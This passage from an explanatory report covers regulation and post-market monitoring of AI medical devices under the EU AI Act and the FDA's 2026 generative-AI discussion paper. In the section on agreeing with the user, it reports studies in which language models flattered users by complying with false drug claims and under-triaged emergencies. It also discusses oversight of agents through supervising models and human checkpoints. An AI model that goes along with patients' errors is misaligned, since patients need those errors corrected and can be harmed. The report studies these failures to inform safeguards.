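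This gives makers the same bad incentive that the FDA was trying to remove. A company could avoid the Act by leaving a drifting model unchanged, but might have to meet every requirement if it retrained the model thoroughly. The European Union does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design, so a company's obligations after retraining depend largely on how regulators interpret that term.

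The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 which requirements it can limit because medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit the articles on risk management, data, human oversight and quality systems, among others. It can't limit Article 26, which covers hospitals' duties, or Article 72, which covers the maker's monitoring.

### Whether medical devices should be exempt

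The industry's main argument is that separate AI requirements would duplicate existing ones. The medical-device rules already require a maker to manage risks, keep technical files, monitor its product and pass an independent assessment. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that lawmakers should write any AI requirements into those rules, which would avoid overlapping obligations and keep the same standard of safety. Two sets of paperwork could also slow useful updates.

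There is also a practical argument. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that its members may need a new designation before they can assess devices under the Act, and that governments may not be ready to begin designating them until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and the association expects bottlenecks. The final text helps by temporarily allowing existing notified bodies to assess AI systems, but its preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months. It would expire in January 2028, about six months before the requirements begin.

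Three academic lawyers argued against an exemption in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, written in March 2026 while Parliament was considering the move. They argue that device law was not designed for problems such as biased training data, and warn that copying the Act's safeguards into it would depend on later decisions with no guaranteed date or content. Most importantly, they point out that device law concentrates on manufacturers and puts no comparable duties on hospitals and other organisations that use AI, although much of the risk arises there.

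The argument about hospitals is the strongest one on either side. Team-NB says that developers would have faced the same requirements with or without an exemption, because lawmakers would have transferred them into device law. If so, an exemption would have changed little about their safety work, but it could have removed the duties in Article 26 without replacing them. The argument about delay is weaker now, since the duties are two years away even without an exemption.

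In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the medical-device rules to make them the main framework for devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. If the revision passes before August 2028, hospitals' duties under the Act may change before they take effect.

### Recalls after authorisation

Who should monitor devices depends partly on how often they go wrong after authorisation. The best-known figures come from a research letter by a Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale team, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. The team searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised up to November 2024. It found that 60 of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

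The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so the 182 recalls are not independent evidence about AI devices in general. The FDA also counts corrections as recalls, and a maker can often correct software with an update instead of having hospitals return the product. The fault may be unrelated to the trained model, such as a defective cable or display.

The finding that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation does not by itself show that recalls peak early. Many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't have been recalled in its third. If devices were recalled at a steady rate and each had been on sale for 2.3 years, 43% of the recalls would fall in the first year (1 ÷ 2.3). For the same reason, the comparison with other devices that Reuters cites is fair only if both groups had been on sale for about the same time.

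The letter shows that problems serious enough to justify a recall often appear within months of launch, so monitoring has to begin on the first day. It can't show how many models drifted, because makers don't recall a device for a decline in performance that nobody measured.

### The TruDi reports

The maker of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, added AI to a product that surgeons were already using. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One describes a punctured skull base, and another describes a leak of the fluid that surrounds the brain. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

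Both patients are suing in Texas. One suit claims the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Acclarent, which announced the AI feature, denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, also disputes any link to the AI. Reuters could not verify the claims in the suits.

The reports don't establish a cause. Their yearly number rose about ninefold after the change, but if surgeons were also doing nine times as many operations with the system, the rate per operation would be the same. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored.

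A better investigation would need the number of operations with each software version, which the maker would normally have. It would also need recordings that compare the instrument's position according to the system with its actual position, which the hospital might have. If the error rate had risen with the new version, the maker could have rolled it back while looking for the cause.

### Maker or hospital

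In response to the FDA's 2025 request for comments, device makers mostly defended the existing system and hospitals asked for more from vendors, with each group partly describing what the other has.

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Often, through logs from many sites | For its own patients |
| Labels | Seldom | In its records, often late or incomplete |
| Knowledge of local changes | Little | Good, if departments tell each other |
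| Power to repair the model | Yes | Usually no |
| Power to stop using it | By recall or remote shutdown | At once |

A maker can measure a device's performance sooner than a single hospital can if it has results from many hospitals. For the brain-scan software, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points either way takes about 384 bleeds. A hospital with five bleeds a day would need 77 days to collect them, while a maker with results from 50 such hospitals would need less than two days.

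But pooled results can hide a local failure. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% at one of the 50 hospitals, the overall figure would fall only to 89.2%. The maker would probably attribute that drop to chance. The hospital could detect such a large fall within a few weeks and would know that it had just replaced its scanner. Someone therefore has to calculate results for each site as well as the pooled results.

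Makers and hospitals both have an incentive not to find a decline in a device's performance, because the maker may then have to announce a recall and the hospital may lose a tool that its staffing depends on. This is a good reason to send the results to a third party, such as a professional registry, that has nothing to gain from either finding.

The most workable division gives each task to whoever can do it. The hospital would supply labels, watch for changes in its own equipment and patients, and decide when to suspend the tool. The maker would pool the results, send each hospital its own figures, and repair the model. The maker should probably pay the larger share of the cost, because it can spread the expense across all its customers, while a rural hospital with no data specialist can do little more than send a sample of outcomes.

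Hospitals take a legal risk when they repair a model themselves, because under the AI Act an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the maker's legal duties for it. The 2026 amendments require the original maker to help in that situation, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. A hospital that retrained a sepsis model on its own patients' data could still be responsible for a conformity assessment. Adjusting an alert threshold within the maker's instructions is much less likely to have that effect.

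A purchase contract can settle much of this before any new law applies. The hospital could agree to send outcomes for a random sample of patients each month. The maker could agree to announce every update in advance, keep the previous version available and record the version number with each output. Without that number, neither side can tell whether a decline in performance began with an update or with a change in the hospital.

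## Generative and agentic medical devices, 2023 to 2026

A purchase contract can require a device's maker to announce updates and keep the old version available, but the maker can do this only if it controls the model. Many makers of generative AI tools, which compose new content such as text or images, don't control the model. They often rent a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained by a supplier such as OpenAI, and add their own instructions, medical references and screens. If the supplier changes the model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing.

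Some of these tools are also agentic, meaning they can take actions such as ordering a drug or a blood test. They usually work through several steps and operate other software.

The FDA has authorised few generative devices, if any. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that there were none. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, names one called UpDoc, a patient follow-up tool that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department doesn't count it.

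Other generative devices are close to FDA authorization. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, received "breakthrough" status in 2026. That status is meant to ease development and review but does not permit a sale. Many other products stay outside FDA review. Dexcom, for example, added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said that it needed no application.

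### Why the older safeguards fit badly

A sepsis model receives a fixed list of measurements and returns a number, so its maker can test it on a representative sample of patients. But a chatbot accepts any question in any wording, including half-remembered drug names and patients' factual errors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

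The answers also vary between runs, because most language models generate text partly at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 2% of the time. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing a safe answer. The tester would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer at least once ($0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$), and those tests would cover only one wording of one question.

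Open-ended answers often have no single correct label to check against. Two good doctors may write different treatment plans for the same patient, so a plan that differs from the one in the records isn't necessarily wrong. The law firm WSGR lists the comparisons that the FDA is considering instead: a clinical reference standard, the judgement of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the typical performance of clinicians in practice. All of these cost more than looking up a diagnosis code. Statistical monitoring needs a count of right and wrong answers, so it becomes slow and expensive if an expert has to read each answer.

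A locked sepsis model drifts because the hospital around it changes, but with a generative device the software can change too. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists several parts that can change, including the prompts (the maker's standing instructions), the retrieval of reference documents and the guardrails that block unsafe answers. The maker controls some of these parts but may know little about how its supplier trained or tested the underlying model.

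### Agreeing with the user and giving harmful advice

Developers train language models partly to give answers that people like, and people like to be agreed with. As a result, the models tend to go along with users' mistakes. This tendency, called sycophancy, is a form of misalignment because patients need their mistakes corrected.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*, using pairs of names for the same drug. A typical request claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. The researchers gave requests like this for 50 drugs to five models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The GPT models complied every time, although they could match the two names correctly when asked directly, so a test of medical knowledge would have missed the problem.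 When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, the GPT models refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but a newer product did badly on a different test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues examined the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, which produced 960 answers. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

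Tests on written cases exaggerate some dangers and miss others, because a real patient might mention something that settles the question or leave out what matters most. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through medical scenarios, some of them with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any source they liked. Good results from testing a device without users therefore don't show that it will work when people use it.

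*First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, is more favourable to the models. It tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, but the best models were safer than the generalist doctors who answered the same questions. About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test. Limiting what a model may do gives little protection against such errors.

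None of these figures can be assumed to hold for a model released after the test. Suppliers replace models within months, and a study can take a year to appear, so published evidence nearly always describes an older version than the one in use.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it places no obligations on manufacturers. On its web page for the paper, the FDA says it has not addressed whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

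The paper grades the risk of a software function on two axes, activity and consequences. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis: providing information without directing action, providing information that directs action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, based on the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Three products based on the paper's examples show how the axes work. The consequence ratings here are illustrative.

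| Product | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores a patient's risk of future heart disease | Informs without directing | Moderate: preventive treatment starts late or needlessly |
| Chatbot that tells a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Directs an action | Severe: a heart attack goes untreated |
| Agent that starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a suspected stroke | Acts under supervision | Severe: the drug can cause fatal bleeding |

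Acting autonomously doesn't by itself place a product at the highest risk level. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that autonomously starts stroke treatment. A disclaimer doesn't lower the risk level much, since the FDA notes that "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive.

The activity axis can understate the chatbot's risk. The chatbot ranks below the stroke agent because it only gives advice, but a doctor supervises the agent, and the person with chest pain may be at home alone. For this reason, the FDA is considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier. It is also considering a higher rating for measurements that users can't check themselves, even if the device doesn't tell anyone to act on them.

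For testing before sale, the paper borrows from the way that doctors qualify. Nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient. Doctors sit examinations and then practise under supervision, and the FDA's "competency-based" approach would have two similar parts:

1. Benchmarking would test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it, on prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, which include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended use, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers when a tester rewords the question. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, and so would refusing reasonable questions.
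2. Clinical confirmation would test the device in conditions closer to real care. The options range from past patients' data and shadow mode to actors playing patients, review by clinicians and a prospective trial. The evidence would depend on the device's risk, and many devices might not need a trial.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out a gap in this plan. A test needs a pass mark, which normally comes from the device's design requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for software with varied and changing outputs. A chatbot that sends one emergency in 20 to the wrong place might still be better than the telephone advice it replaces.

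After launch, makers could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever someone changes the underlying model. They could also watch for drift, and independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Benchmarks, like a set of known scans, can show that the model has changed, but not that a new kind of patient is using it. Sampled review covers real patients but easily misses rare errors. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 10 of them. If clinicians read a random 5%, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 10 ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). They would do better to read every conversation that mentions chest pain or an overdose, plus a random sample of the rest.

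The FDA also asks whether other software could do some of the monitoring. Such software could check every conversation, but a supervising model from the same supplier might have the same weaknesses as the first model. The agency recognises that someone would have to evaluate the supervising model too.

The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain from cheaper applications, argues that a study before launch tests a single fixed version, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. That is a fair point about software that changes every few months. But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it, and it protects later patients only if someone with the power to stop the device is willing to do so. Lenz notes that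 the FDA has accepted this kind of exchange in principle before but has been reluctant to use it.

The FDA asks a separate question about changes by a supplier. An authorised change plan can cover updates that the device maker foresees, but Hall Render points out that generative systems may evolve in ways that are hard to specify in advance. One proposal is a voluntary "master file", in which a supplier would give the FDA confidential details of its model, including its known failures, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. In its question about the scheme, the FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

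Formal rules may be years away. The FDA took more than five years to get from its first paper on change plans to final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that generative AI could follow a similar path. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require new legislation.

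### What providers and industry replied

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. Their main reason, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), is that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Hospital Association made a similar case to the FDA in 2025.

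The experiments on automation bias support the providers' position. Blaming doctors for every software error they accept would punish them for a predictable weakness and leave the software unchanged. But a maker that licenses its model from another company can't fully inspect it either. Makers would need contracts with their suppliers before they could take on this responsibility in practice.

Industry wants flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supports the idea of two axes but objects to using them as a new classification system. Its reasons are fairly specific:

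- The line between informing and directing is unclear, so two companies could describe similar products differently. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples.
- If a small difference in position brought much heavier duties, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.
- "Competency" suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather test the particular tasks that a device has to do.
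- A tool for patients isn't always riskier than one for doctors, because some tools only prepare a patient for a later appointment.

The requested worked examples would help everyone, including the hospitals. The argument about patients is weaker for a tool that gives urgent advice. In Bean's trial, users got far less information from the models than the models could provide, and no professional was there to notice.

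The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because a maker could accept responsibility for performance and still choose how to demonstrate it. The harder dispute is over who should pay for monitoring and who should do it. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's paper gives makers the responsibility, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that vendors should keep their products working well but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

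### A model that checks the clinician in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, used a GPT-4o tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during visits. The tool showed green if it found no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a possible danger to the patient. Clinicians had to look at a red warning but could reject it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians ignored many of the tool's warnings until managers and colleagues encouraged them to respond.

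The reviewers judged records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the records more than it improves care. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they didn't feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. Penda had arranged a randomised trial with PATH, a global health organisation, to measure patients' outcomes more directly.

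This design is one of the safer ways to use a language model. If the tool crashes, the clinician carries on as before, and a false warning takes up only a minute or two. The remaining danger is that a mistaken green signal could reassure a clinician, as an unmarked mammogram reassured the NHS readers.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is moving from having a doctor check every decision to letting software act alone. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic that suspends some state rules. Doctronic's software asks patients about their condition and can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids.

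Physician review decreases in stages. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the prescriptions take effect. They check later renewals after the prescriptions are issued, and eventually check only a sample. The same software would therefore move from supervised towards autonomous action on the FDA's axis of activity without any change in its code.

If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule used earlier for insulin pumps. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The first step can rule out software that is often wrong, but the later reviews have to find the rarer errors, and by then some patients will already have the drug.

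The main performance figure at the launch came from Doctronic itself, which told the state that its treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, where the danger is usually that something has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a new drug that interacts with the old one. Evaluating renewals would require data on how often doctors overruled the software in each drug class, and on how many patients later came to harm compared with patients who renewed in the ordinary way.

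The pilot also needs a way to return to stricter review. If sampled reviews revealed several errors in one class, the state could again require review before prescribing in that class. It should do the same after an update to the underlying model, because the 250 checks were of the old version.

### Fail-safes for agents

An agent's maker can limit what the agent does, but the limits have to sit in a separate program between the model and the outside world, like the safety layer over an insulin controller. For prescription renewals, that program might pass a request only if the drug is on an approved list, the dose is unchanged and the supply is no longer than 90 days. If a patient persuaded the model to double a dose, the program would block the request. It would not stop the renewal of an approved drug that the patient should no longer take.

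Long tasks need human checkpoints because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one error in 18% of 20-step tasks, if the errors are independent ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$). A person asked to approve all 20 steps would soon approve them without checking. The agent should instead ask for approval before steps that nobody can undo, such as giving a drug, and look up records and draft orders without it. Innolitics lists human checkpoints before irreversible actions among the FDA's proposed tests for agents. The person should see the original laboratory result or drug list, since the agent's summary may repeat its error.

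Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose it is replacing one blood thinner with another. If it stops after cancelling the old drug but before ordering the new one, the patient has no protection against clots. If it orders the new drug first and stops before cancelling the old one, the patient may get both drugs and bleed. The hospital's ordering system should make both changes together or make neither.

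A device maker can guard against unannounced changes by pinning the model, which means using one dated version that the supplier agrees not to alter. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for this and for notice of changes. Pinning only delays changes, because suppliers retire old versions, and a pinned model also misses safety improvements.

The maker needs a fixed set of test cases to rerun after every change to the model, the prompts or the reference documents. Innolitics has proposed rerunning them every night to catch unannounced updates by a supplier. Suppose a device normally fails 10 of 200 cases. If an update raises its failure rate from 5% to 15%, it will fail about 30, which is easy to notice. A rise to 7% means about 14 failures, which could also be ordinary nightly variation. For the most dangerous cases, such as a child who has swallowed pills, the maker can run each case many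 times and block the update if any answer is unsafe. The cases should stay private, because a supplier that trains its next model on them will raise the score without making the device safer.

Referral to a person handles cases that the other measures miss. As with a model that defers unclear scans, referral should not depend only on the model's own confidence. A simple program can check for words such as "chest pain" or "pregnant" and pass the conversation to a nurse, whatever the model was about to answer. The agent's work also has to pass to a person when the supplier's service is down. If a renewal agent contacts patients two weeks before their tablets run out, rather than on the last day, a doctor has time to take over.
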